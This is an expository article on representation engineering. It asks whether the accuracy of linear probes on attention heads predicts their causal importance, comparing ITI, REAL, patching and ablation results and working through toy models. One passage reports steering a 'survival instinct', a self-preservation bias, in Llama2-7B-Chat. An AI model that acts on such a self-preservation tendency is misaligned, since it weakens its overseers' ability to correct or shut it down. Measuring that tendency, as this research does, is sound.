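# Probe accuracy and the causal importance of attention heads in representation engineering

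## Head outputs, linear probes and causal interventions

Representation engineering methods read concepts such as honesty or harmfulness from a language model's internal activations, and edit those activations to change the model's behaviour. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, call these two steps representation reading and representation control. Some methods make their edits at attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. One of them, Inference-Time Intervention, chooses which heads to edit by how accurately a simple classifier can tell true answers from false ones using each head's output alone. Researchers disagree about whether this accuracy identifies the heads that affect the model's behaviour.

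### How a layer adds head outputs to the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. A layer leaves the vector in place and adds to it. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, write the update as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} W_O^{l,h}\, a_l^h + \mathrm{mlp}_l$$

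Here $x_l$ is the residual stream at one position as it enters layer $l$, a vector of $d$ numbers. The sum runs over the layer's $H$ heads, and $a_l^h$ is the output of head $h$, a vector of $d/H$ numbers. The matrix $W_O^{l,h}$, that head's share of the output projection, converts this output into a vector of length $d$. The last term comes from the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately.

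A head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, and these weights sum to one. A learned matrix maps the residual stream at each of these positions to a short vector, and $a_l^h$ is the weighted sum of these vectors.

Within each layer, the heads add their contributions to the residual stream first, and the MLP then computes its own from the updated stream. The equation doesn't show this order, but the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it explicit by giving the intermediate state its own symbol. An edit to one head therefore alters the MLP's output in the same layer and, through the MLP and the stream, everything in later layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these become probabilities for the next token. Since layers only add to the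 stream, each head also has a direct path to the logits. Direct logit attribution estimates a head's effect through this path alone, ignoring what later layers do with its contribution.

Most probing and editing of single heads happens at $a_l^h$, after attention and before the output projection. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the original implementation concatenates the head outputs and multiplies them by one large matrix, which is mathematically equivalent to splitting the matrix by head. But after that multiplication, each number can mix contributions from all the heads. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the multiplication. On GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the effects measured this way had a correlation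 of only 0.057 with the effects of zeroing the real head outputs, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a label from activations while the model itself stays fixed. For one head, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, use the logistic form

$$p(a_l^h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\langle \theta,\, a_l^h \rangle}}$$

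where $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the head output, and the angle brackets denote multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. When the result exceeds 0.5 the probe predicts "true".

Li and colleagues took their data from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They paired the questions with true and false answers to get 5,918 examples, ran each one through Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, and stored every head's output at the last token. They randomly assigned four fifths of the examples to training and one fifth to validation, and fitted a separate probe to each head. Probe accuracy is the share of validation examples that a probe classifies correctly. Accuracy on the training examples would overstate how well the probe works on new ones, because a probe can fit chance patterns in its training data.

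On data with equal numbers of true and false examples, random guessing scores 50%, so a probe at that level has found nothing usable in the head. The probe on the best head in LLaMA-7B, the 18th in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%, while those on many other heads stayed near chance. TruthfulQA has on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so always answering "false" would score about 56%, which is a fairer baseline than 50%.

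Even at 83% accuracy, the classes overlap considerably. If the values of $\langle \theta, a \rangle$ for true and for false examples formed two bell curves of equal width, their averages would be about 1.9 standard deviations apart.

Probe accuracy is calculated only from head outputs and labels. TruthfulQA provides prewritten answers, so the score does not depend on what LLaMA-7B would have answered. A successful probe shows that the concept can be decoded from the head, but not whether any later layer uses it.

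### Ablation, patching and steering

An intervention changes a head's output during a run and lets the rest of the model compute from the changed value. Let $F$ be a measure of the model's output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The causal effect of a head is the change in $F$ when only that head's output is altered in a specified way. Three kinds of alteration are common.

**Ablation** removes the head's contribution:

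$$\text{effect} = F(a) - F(\tilde a), \qquad \tilde a = 0 \ \text{(zero ablation)} \quad \text{or} \quad \tilde a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(q_i) \ \text{(mean ablation)}$$

where $q_1, \dots, q_N$ are the prompts of some dataset. Zero ablation deletes everything the head adds, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation keeps that constant part and deletes only what varies. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Either replacement can give later layers an input unlike any they met in training, which is one source of misleading results.

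In Huang's corrected experiment, the task was to continue a repeated sequence of words. Zeroing the five most important heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, measured on examples not used to choose the heads. A drop of 0.412 multiplies the word's probability by about 0.66. The average drop for matched control sets of five random heads was 0.029.

**Activation patching** replaces a head's output with the same head's output from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with two prompts: a clean one, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in". The prompts need the same number of tokens so that positions line up. The procedure takes three runs. The experimenter runs the clean prompt and stores the head outputs, runs the corrupted prompt, and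 then runs the corrupted prompt again with one head's output overwritten by its stored clean value. With $F$ as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the normalised effect is

$$E = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}}{F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 that it brought back the full preference for Paris.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $F$ is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, a gap of 6. Patching one head raises $F$ from −2 to −0.5, so its effect is 1.5/6 = 0.25. Patching a second head raises $F$ only to −1.9, an effect of about 0.02. Patching a third lowers $F$ to −2.6, an effect of −0.10, because its clean output pushes the model away from Paris. The first head would rank highest by a wide margin, but the model would still answer "Rome" after the patch. Paris's share of the two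 cities' combined probability would rise only from 12% to 38%. The effects of single heads need not add up to 1, because later layers combine the heads' outputs non-linearly.

Patching is more selective than ablation because it detects only heads whose output differs between the two prompts in a way that affects $F$. A head that helps the model answer with a city at all, and works identically on both prompts, would have a patching effect near zero, even though ablating it could ruin the answer.

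**Steering** adds a concept direction to the head's output:

$$a \;\rightarrow\; a + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

In this formula $\theta$ may be the probe's weight vector or the difference of means, rescaled to length one. The difference of means is the average output on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. The number $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\langle \theta, a \rangle$ over a set of examples, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. Activations differ in size between heads, so multiplying by $\sigma$ makes a given value of $\alpha$ comparable across them. If $\sigma$ is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 5, the output moves by 2.0 along $\theta$ and does not change in directions perpendicular to it.

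After the output projection, the shift adds the same vector, $\alpha\,\sigma\,W_O^{l,h}\theta$, to the residual stream for every prompt. Patching instead inserts a value that the head produced on some other text. A shift of five standard deviations can move the head's output well outside the range that ordinary text produces.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A patch tests different things depending on its direction. Putting a corrupted output into a clean run and checking whether the behaviour degrades tests whether the head is necessary to maintain that behaviour. The Paris example instead puts a clean output into a corrupted run, where recovery of the behaviour indicates that the head is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and give a toy case in which components A and B both feed a component C, which determines the output.

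| How C depends on A and B | Corrupt A in a clean run | Restore A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | Behaviour breaks | No recovery |
| C needs only one of them | No damage | Behaviour returns |

In the upper row, A is necessary but not sufficient. In the lower row, it is sufficient but not necessary, so an experimenter who only damages components would conclude that A does nothing. Real models contain this kind of redundancy, in which a backup head makes up for a damaged one.

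"Sufficient" also has a stricter use, in which the experimenter keeps a set of heads and ablates all the others. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) applied this test to models that process both images and text. A sparse set of heads was strongly necessary for predicting directional relations, but no small set was sufficient on its own. The sufficiency score rose above 0.5 only when at least 71% of the heads were left intact.

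### Three questions about a head

Researchers can use these tools to answer three separate questions about a head and a concept. Probe accuracy measures whether the concept can be read from the head's output. Ablating the head, or patching in corrupted values, tests whether the model needs the head for the behaviour. Steering the head, or patching in a value from another prompt, tests whether editing the head can change the behaviour.

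Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that ranks associations below the effects of interventions. They place the reading question on a lower rung than the other two because a probe measures an association, and on this scheme no amount of associational evidence alone establishes an effect. Interventions also have limits. If an edit changes how often a model refuses requests, Joshi and colleagues would conclude that editing that site changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that it is *the* refusal mechanism.

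Probing, steering and ablation can give different results for the same head. If the output projection shrinks $\theta$ almost to nothing, a probe on $a_l^h$ keeps its accuracy because it is applied before the projection, but steering along $\theta$ adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If a head passes on the subject of a question, the model may need it for any answer, true or false, yet a truthfulness probe on it could still perform at chance. The model may also not need a head whose function other components can take over, even though steering strongly along $\theta$ at that head changes the answer.

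Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran tests of this kind on a head in the first layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The head belongs to a set of five whose removal damaged the addition and subtraction of clock times far more than other tasks. Task information was readable from the head, and after ablation, restoring its original output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt to test whether the model would add instead. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but in a control, output from another subtraction prompt raised the corresponding score by 1.338. The patch had carried over general features of the source prompt rather than a specific instruction to add, so this edit failed to switch the operation even though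 the head was readable and necessary.

### Where the disagreement lies

Li and colleagues choose heads by probe accuracy, on the view that the heads from which a concept is easiest to read are promising places to edit it. Ranking heads this way takes only stored activations and one small classifier per head. Critics of probing reply that an accurate probe may pick up information that the rest of the model ignores, so its accuracy alone is no reason to expect that editing the head will have an effect. Advocates of patching would rank heads by their measured effect. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that this takes more compute, since each head needs its own forward pass. The resulting ranking is also specific to the prompts and the $F$ used.

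Experiments can test whether probe accuracy and causal effect correlate across heads, and whether heads chosen by one measure steer better than heads chosen by the other. Patching is a fair test of causal importance only if its rankings hold up when heads are redundant and when the prompts change. It is harder to tell from steering success rates whether the unedited model was using a head for the concept, because a strong enough push there may change the output even if it wasn't.

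## The case for choosing heads by probe accuracy

Choosing heads by probe accuracy means using a measurement designed for reading a concept to decide where to edit. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the field in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading and control. They call their approach top-down because it starts from patterns of activity across many units rather than from the individual neurons and connections that produce them.

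### Reading vectors and how to test them

Their basic reading method has three steps. The researcher first writes a prompt template that directs the model to the concept. For truthfulness, it presents a question with an answer and ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The researcher then fills the template with pairs of texts, usually between 5 and 128 pairs, and stores the residual stream at the last token, where the model is about to name an amount. Finally, the researcher subtracts the two stored vectors in each pair, rescales each difference to length one, and applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most:

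$$D_i = \frac{H(s_i) - H(s_i')}{\lVert H(s_i) - H(s_i') \rVert}, \qquad v = \text{first principal component of } \{D_i\}, \qquad \text{score}(s) = \langle v, H(s) \rangle$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_i'$ are the two texts in a pair, $H(s)$ is the stored vector for text $s$ at some layer, and $v$ is the reading vector. If the texts in each pair differ mainly in the concept, the concept should account for most of the variation among the differences. The method therefore needs labels only to decide which direction along $v$ means more of the concept. Zou and colleagues found that even random pairs often work, although in a small sample the first component sometimes picks up a superficial feature instead.

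"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" proposes four kinds of test for a reading vector. Correlation experiments check whether the vector's scores predict the concept on new examples. Manipulation experiments strengthen or suppress activity along the vector and look for a change in behaviour. Termination experiments remove that activity and measure how much performance drops, which tests necessity. Recovery experiments remove the concept completely, put the identified activity back and measure how much performance returns, which tests sufficiency. Most of the paper's experiments are of the first two kinds.

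Zou and colleagues applied three of the tests to the concept of utility, meaning how pleasant a described situation is, in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. The direction that read utility most accurately was the weights of a logistic regression, the type of classifier Inference-Time Intervention uses as its probe. But adding or subtracting that direction changed the model's output little or not at all. The difference between the activations for the words "Love" and "Hate" both read utility and steered the model well, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The difference of means did best across the three tests. The researchers concluded that accurate reading does not guarantee control, and that a reading method deserves more trust if its directions also steer the model.

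A gap between reading and control also appeared on TruthfulQA. When LLaMA-2-Chat-7B chose the answer with the highest likelihood, it was right on 31.0% of the questions. Choosing the answer with the highest truthfulness score from a reading vector raised this to between 55% and 59%, depending on the texts used to compute the vector. Adding a reading vector to the model's activations and again choosing by likelihood gave only 34.1%. A more compute-intensive edit, which computes a new vector for each input from a pair of contrasting prompts, reached 47.9%.

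These experiments compare directions and edits mostly at the level of whole layers. For the 7B model, the more compute-intensive edit changed every third layer from layer 8 onwards, and a lie detector in the same work added up scores from the middle 20 layers. The experiments show that the most readable direction can be a poor one to steer along, but they do not settle whether the most readable heads are good places to steer.

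### From a ranking to an edit

Li and colleagues began with a similar gap in LLaMA-7B, where they reported a 40% difference between the accuracy of their probes and that of the model's own answers. They designed Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) to close it. They measured probe validation accuracy for each of the model's 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32 heads). In each layer, a small group of heads stood out for their accuracy, and most of the layers with high accuracy were early or in the middle of the network. They took this pattern as a reason to edit only some heads.

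ITI sorts the heads by validation accuracy and keeps the top $K$. ITI then adds the steering term $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the output of only those heads at each token the model generates. The direction $\theta$ is normally the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers.

Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for particular values of $K$ and $\alpha$, so they tried a range of both on 81 questions. They settled on $K = 48$, under 5% of the heads, and $\alpha = 15$. For most later experiments they used half of the questions to choose heads and directions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

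The main score multiplies the share of answers that are truthful by the share that are informative. Informativeness matters because the standard prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, and a model that always did so would be perfectly truthful. As the intervention strength $\alpha$ increases, the combined score rises, then falls because stronger interventions produce more of these uninformative answers.

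### What the edits achieved

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% and the truthful share from 32.7% to 66.6%, so nearly all of the new truthful answers were also informative. On Vicuna, another such model, the combined score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, but the truthful share rose more, from 55.6% to 88.6%. These figures imply that the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%.

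The gains on plain LLaMA-7B were smaller. With 5% of the questions available for training, ITI raised the combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, and using both methods raised it to 51.4%. Heads and directions from TruthfulQA also helped on other tests without adjustment. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects.

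Li and colleagues also varied the direction and location of the edit, choosing the best strength for each version. In the table below, KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the edit changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text.

| Site of the edit in LLaMA-7B | Direction | Best $\alpha$ | Truthful × informative (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.5 | 0 |
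| Top heads | Random | 20 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| Top heads | Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Top heads | Difference of means | 20 | 42.3 | 0.27 |
| All heads | Difference of means | 5 | 35.4 | 0.08 |
| Single coordinates | Difference of means | 15 | 39.2 | 1.95 |

The first comparison shows that the direction of the push matters. A push of 20 standard deviations in a random direction raised the score by less than one point, while the same push along the difference of means raised it by almost twelve. Pushing along the probe's weights produced only about a third of that gain. The probe's weights and the difference of means can point in different directions when a head's outputs vary more along some directions than others, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful answers.

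The comparison of sites gives weaker support to head selection. The single-coordinate version used one probe trained on the outputs of all heads together, and edited the 6,144 individual numbers (out of 131,072) with the largest weights, which is as many as 48 heads contain. It scored 3.1 points lower than editing the top heads. That difference could be chance, because in a separate check the score for the top heads had a standard deviation of about 5 points over five runs. Editing the top heads has a clearer advantage in KL divergence, 0.27 against 1.95, which means it disturbed the model much less.

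Steering all heads scored 6.9 points below steering the top ones, but the two versions differ in both which heads they edit and how many. The best strength also dropped from 20 to 5 when all 1,024 heads were steered. The score may be lower because the extra heads were the wrong ones, or because steering so many at once does more damage. A matched control would steer 48 randomly chosen heads, each along its own difference of means. Li and colleagues tested random directions but not random heads, in the main text or the appendices. Their results therefore show that a sparse edit along the right direction works, but not that probe accuracy found better heads than random selection would have. Later researchers have compared ITI's heads with other selections, including random ones. On a synthetic reasoning task, *ChainSearch* (2026) found no consistent gain from either random heads or heads with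 well-separated classes.

### Reasons for trusting the ranking

The practical advantages are considerable. The ranking is cheap to compute, and ITI can find its heads and directions from as few as 40 samples. The edit itself costs almost nothing, because it adds the same vector at every token. A developer can add up the contributions of the chosen heads in each layer and store the total as a constant, or bias, in the output projection:

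$$b_l = \alpha \sum_{h \in S_l} W_O^{l,h}\, \sigma_l^h\, \theta_l^h$$

where $S_l$ is the set of chosen heads in layer $l$. The edited model then runs at the same speed as the original.

Li and colleagues also justify sparsity by reasoning that changing one head rarely disturbs basic abilities such as fluency, as their random-direction result suggests. Small changes at many relevant heads could then add up to a shift in a high-level tendency such as truthfulness, while the other heads work as before.

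Ranking heads by probe accuracy also excludes heads where ITI would steer mostly along noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDEEA* that a head with chance-level accuracy offers no meaningful direction to steer along. If a linear probe can't separate true from false answers at a head, the head's average outputs for the two almost coincide, and the measured difference between them is mostly sampling noise. ITI rescales every direction to length one, so it would push as many standard deviations along this noise as along a real signal at another head.

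The argument is sound for this type of edit, but it supports a cut-off more than a ranking. It explains why a head at 50% is a poor choice but gives no reason to expect a head at 83% to steer better than one at 75%. The order among good heads matters because it determines which of them enter the top 48. Wang and colleagues also note that head accuracies on training and validation data agree closely, and call accuracy a reliable signal for selection. That agreement shows that the measurement is stable, but not that it predicts the effect of an edit.

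Li and colleagues describe head selection as a possible heuristic for making edits sparse, and they make "no claims about mechanistically understanding what ITI does to the model's internal representations". On this modest view, a head can be worth editing even if the unedited model never used it for the concept. Probe accuracy only has to be a good enough guide to which heads are useful to edit, so an occasional accurate head that has no effect when steered would not refute the view.

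### Better classifiers

A defender of probe accuracy can attribute a poor ranking of heads to the probe. If a linear classifier misses some of the information in a head, a more capable classifier should produce a better ranking. Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, explicitly assume that the higher the probe's accuracy, the more of the desired knowledge the head holds. They replaced ITI's linear probe with a small neural network with one hidden layer. Larger networks did worse, probably because they overfitted the limited training data.

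They also averaged each head's output over several tokens instead of using only the last one. Their best version uses the last four tokens of an answer to train the probe and the last six to compute the direction. They measured the results on LLaMA-2-7B with MC1, the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any of the wrong answers offered.

| Version | MC1 (%) | KL |
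|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.54 | 0 |
| ITI | 36.35 | 0.40 |
| ITI with the non-linear probe only | 40.75 | 1.40 |
| ITI with several tokens only | 42.96 | 0.25 |
| Both changes | 50.19 | 0.43 |

The non-linear probe on its own added 4.4 points to ITI's score. This change affects only the choice of heads, so the gain is evidence that a better classifier can find better heads. But it also moved the model much further from the original, with a KL divergence of 1.40, three and a half times that of ordinary ITI. Averaging over several tokens added 6.6 points and changed the model less than ITI did. Because averaging alters the directions as well as the ranking, some of the 13.8-point total gain may not come from the choice of heads.

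Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a more elaborate classifier in *REAL*. They argue that a single head serves several functions, so features related to a behaviour become entangled with others and a linear probe may fail to separate them. For each head, *REAL* trains a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses the head's output and then reconstructs it. In LLaMA-7B, the encoder reduces the output from 128 numbers to 64 and splits these into eight segments. It replaces each segment with the nearest of 32 learned vectors in a codebook, so the output becomes a sequence of eight code numbers, $\kappa$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, pulls together the codes of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels.

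Two small sequence models then learn which code sequences are typical of truthful answers and which of false ones. For a validation example $x$, the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that these models assign to its code, and the head's rank depends on how well this score separates the classes:

$$r(x) = \log p_{+}(\kappa(x)) - \log p_{-}(\kappa(x)), \qquad \text{AUC} = P\big(r(x^{+}) > r(x^{-})\big)$$

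AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen truthful example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for a head that does no better than chance and 1 for a head that separates the two perfectly. *REAL* steers the heads with the highest AUC along the ordinary difference of means, and steers more strongly at heads with higher AUC.

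Zhan and colleagues describe the overlap between the top 48 heads on this measure and ITI's top 48 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as minimal. They present this as a failure of linear probes. It also weakens the idea that readability identifies one particular set of heads, because two classifiers applied to the same outputs for the same concept ranked largely different heads highest.

They report an average relative improvement of 20% over ITI in steering towards truthfulness, and as much as 81.5% on one model. The scores without steering put these figures in perspective:

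| Model | No steering (MC1, %) | ITI | *REAL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 25.46 | 27.42 | 34.27 |
| Llama2-7B | 26.89 | 32.90 | 39.29 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.52 | 32.80 | 36.97 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 35.38 | 35.01 | 38.68 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.56 | 36.71 | 42.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.53 | 30.72 | 45.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.21 | 24.48 | 44.43 |

*REAL* beat the unsteered model in every case. But ITI made four of the seven models worse, which inflates *REAL*'s improvement over ITI on those models. The 81.5% improvement comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI cut the score from 40.21% to 24.48%. Compared with no steering, *REAL* raised that model's score by 4.2 points, or about 10%.

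Zhan and colleagues suggest that ITI fails on the newer models because of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. Wang and colleagues tuned the strength and number of heads for each model, and ITI then raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 0.706 to 0.752. This suggests that poorly chosen settings could account for part of the failure, although the two papers used different measures.

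A better test of head selection holds the number of heads fixed. Zhan and colleagues did this on Llama2-7B-Chat, using a version of *REAL* that steers every chosen head with equal strength. Without steering, the model scored 28.52%. Steering only the top head gave 30.88% for *REAL* and 27.25% for ITI, and steering ten heads gave 37.62% and 31.44%. With all 1,024 heads steered, and therefore no selection, both methods fell to 17.82%. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters and that one classifier can be better than another for choosing them.

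However, the size of the advantage depends on the intervention strength. With 48 heads and strengths of 5 or 10, the two selections scored within half a point of each other. At a strength of 20, ITI dropped to 26.09%, while *REAL* reached 38.14%. If each method uses its best strength from the sweep, *REAL* leads by about 3 points.

A comparison of layers also supports choosing heads by probe accuracy. Zhan and colleagues combined the head scores into a score for each layer, then steered Llama2-7B-Chat at either the five highest-scoring or the five lowest-scoring layers. One behaviour they tested was survival instinct, a bias towards self-preservation. Switching from negative to positive steering raised the average probability of an answer showing this bias from 0.322 to 0.618 at the top layers, but only from 0.355 to 0.490 at the bottom ones. The two sets of layers may also differ in depth,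 which could itself affect how well steering works, so the comparison is not a matched control.

More powerful classifiers take longer to train than linear probes. Training *REAL* takes about 50 seconds per head, or roughly 14 hours for 1,024 heads run one after another, although they can run in parallel. A non-linear ranking also may not suit a linear edit. Suppose a head's outputs for true answers formed a ring around its outputs for false ones. A non-linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly, but both would have the same average, so the difference of means would give no direction to steer along. A linear probe would correctly reject this head.

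Both refinements still rank heads by how well a classifier separates labelled examples, not by how much editing each head changes the model's output. If a head's readability and its influence on the output differ for reasons other than a weak classifier, a stronger classifier will not remove the difference.

### Accuracy ranking in current use

The original linear ranking remains in use in 2026. *IDEEA* chooses heads as ITI does but replaces ITI's single direction with several candidates for each head. To find them, it clusters the head's outputs on positive and negative examples, pairs each negative cluster with a positive one, and takes the vector between their centres. During generation, it uses the candidate that best fits the head's current output. Wang and colleagues tested the method on six instruction-tuned models, using the product of the truthfulness and informativeness scores on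 TruthfulQA.

Their better version raised the score by 34.2% on average relative to the unedited models, compared with 16.2% for ITI. Both methods select heads by probe accuracy, so the difference comes from the directions they use. ITI improved four of the models and made two worse. On Llama2 7B, the score fell from 0.567 to 0.509 because the share of uninformative answers grew from 37% to 45%.

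Wang and colleagues also tested methods that don't select heads. Adding one difference-of-means vector to the residual stream at a single layer gave an average gain of 10.8%, and projecting whole-layer activations onto favourable subspaces gave 17.4%. ITI's result lies between the two, so on these models choosing heads by accuracy was competitive with editing whole layers but not clearly better. The tests also supported the argument that ITI needs little compute. For a 7B model, collecting the activations took five minutes on a graphics processor, and the researchers could reuse them for every setting they tried.

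Other researchers apply the ranking much less selectively. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) ranks heads by linear probe accuracy in two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On competition mathematics problems, steering about the top 38% of heads, roughly eight times the proportion that ITI edits in LLaMA-7B, gave the best balance between accuracy and reasoning length. When the selection is this broad, the ranking mainly serves to exclude the heads with the lowest probe accuracy, and the argument about noisy directions supports this use best.

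The information may also be spread widely across heads. Hoscilowicz and colleagues found that their non-linear probes could read truthfulness from many more heads than linear ones could, especially in the first six layers. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a signal related to whether the model's answers are correct. In a model with 960 heads, the top 48 held only 15.8% of the total predictive signal measured by non-linear probes, and reaching 80% took 526 heads. An even spread would have put 5% in the top 48, so some heads carry more than others, but most of the signal lies outside the small set that an ITI-style edit would change.

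Even where a few heads stand out, editing them can fail. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) repeated the ITI procedure on a different task with a Llama model, whose best head reached a validation accuracy of 78.5%. None of the 16 combinations of head count (from 8 to 48) and strength (four values) produced a gain on the validation data.

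## The case that readable information may go unused

Critics of probing are not surprised when a probe reads a head accurately but editing that head has no effect. Probe accuracy depends only on the head's outputs and the labels, whereas the head's effect on the answer also depends on the output projection and on how later layers process the resulting vector. Two models could therefore produce identical outputs at some head even though those outputs affect the answer in only one of them. A probe would score the same on both, so the score alone couldn't distinguish them.

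### A perfect probe on an unused unit

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a tiny network in which this happens. It takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and returns their sum through three internal units:

$$u_1 = i + j, \qquad u_2 = i + j + k, \qquad u_3 = k, \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot u_1 + 1\cdot u_2 + 0\cdot u_3$$

A probe on $u_1$ recovers $i+j$ without error, and a probe on $u_3$ recovers $k$. Patching shows that the network does not add these two values to produce its output, although a researcher might conclude from the probes that it does. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. If the network added $u_1$ and $u_3$, replacing $u_1$ with 9, its value on the input (4, 5, 6), would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6 because the weight on $u_1$ is zero.

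The example proves that information can be perfectly decodable and still have no effect on the output, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then probed many layers and token positions for the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases. Probes succeeded at nearly every location, but swapping in activations from other sentence pairs changed the answer in the predicted way at only a few.

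### Size and direction

Probe accuracy does not depend on the size of a head's output. If we multiply a head's output by 0.001 on every prompt, a probe with weights 1000 times larger gives the same scores, since $\langle 1000\,\theta,\ 0.001\,a\rangle = \langle \theta, a\rangle$. The best achievable accuracy is therefore unchanged. (A probe with a penalty on large weights would need rescaled inputs.) But the head now contributes only a thousandth as much to the residual stream. ITI's edit also shrinks, because its step is a multiple of $\sigma$, the spread of the head's outputs. If the head was among the 48 that ITI selects, it would keep its rank and still be selected, even though both its output and the edit would have almost no effect.

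A simple case shows which quantities the two measures share. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between a head's mean outputs on true and on false examples, and let the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describe how its outputs vary within each class. If both classes are equally common and form Gaussian clouds with the same $\Sigma$, then

$$\text{best linear accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\right), \qquad \text{average patching effect} \approx g^{\top} W_O\, \Delta$$

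where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $g$ is the gradient of the output measure $F$, meaning how much $F$ changes per unit of change in each number of the residual stream. The effect here is the change in $F$ from replacing an output on a false example with one on a true example. The approximation holds for small changes and a roughly constant $g$.

Both formulas contain $\Delta$, but only the first contains the noise $\Sigma$, and only the second contains $W_O$ and $g$, which describe what the rest of the model does with the output. A head can therefore reach high accuracy because its outputs vary little within each class, yet have no effect because $W_O\Delta$ is perpendicular to $g$.

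### Four heads and one logit

Conversely, a head can influence the model's answer even when no probe can read from its output whether a statement is true. In this example, the label $y$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the sign $s$ is +1 or −1 at random, independently of $y$. The model has four heads, A, B, D and E, with outputs $a$, $b$, $d$ and $e$. The logit for "true" minus the logit for "false" is $2b + 2de$, which averages +4 on true statements and −4 on false ones.

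| Head | Output | Probe accuracy | Average change in logit from patching ($y$ flipped, $s$ fixed) | Average loss for the right answer from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $y$ | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B | $y$ + Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 | 84% | 4 | 2 |
| D | $y \cdot s$ | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| E | $s$ | 50% | 0 | 2 |

Head A gives the label exactly, but $a$ does not appear in the formula for the logit. At head B the two classes have means of +1 and −1, so a probe that checks the sign of $b$ is right with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. Patching B from a prompt with the opposite label changes $b$ by 2 and the logit by 4, on average.

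Head D outputs +1 and −1 equally often whatever the label, so no classifier on D alone can beat 50%. The model can still use D because $d \cdot e = y s^2 = y$. With $s$ fixed, flipping $y$ flips $d$, and the logit moves by 4, as much as for B. A probe that could multiply the outputs of D and E would be perfect, but the methods that rank heads by accuracy probe each head separately. An experimenter who chose two heads by accuracy would take A and B and miss D.

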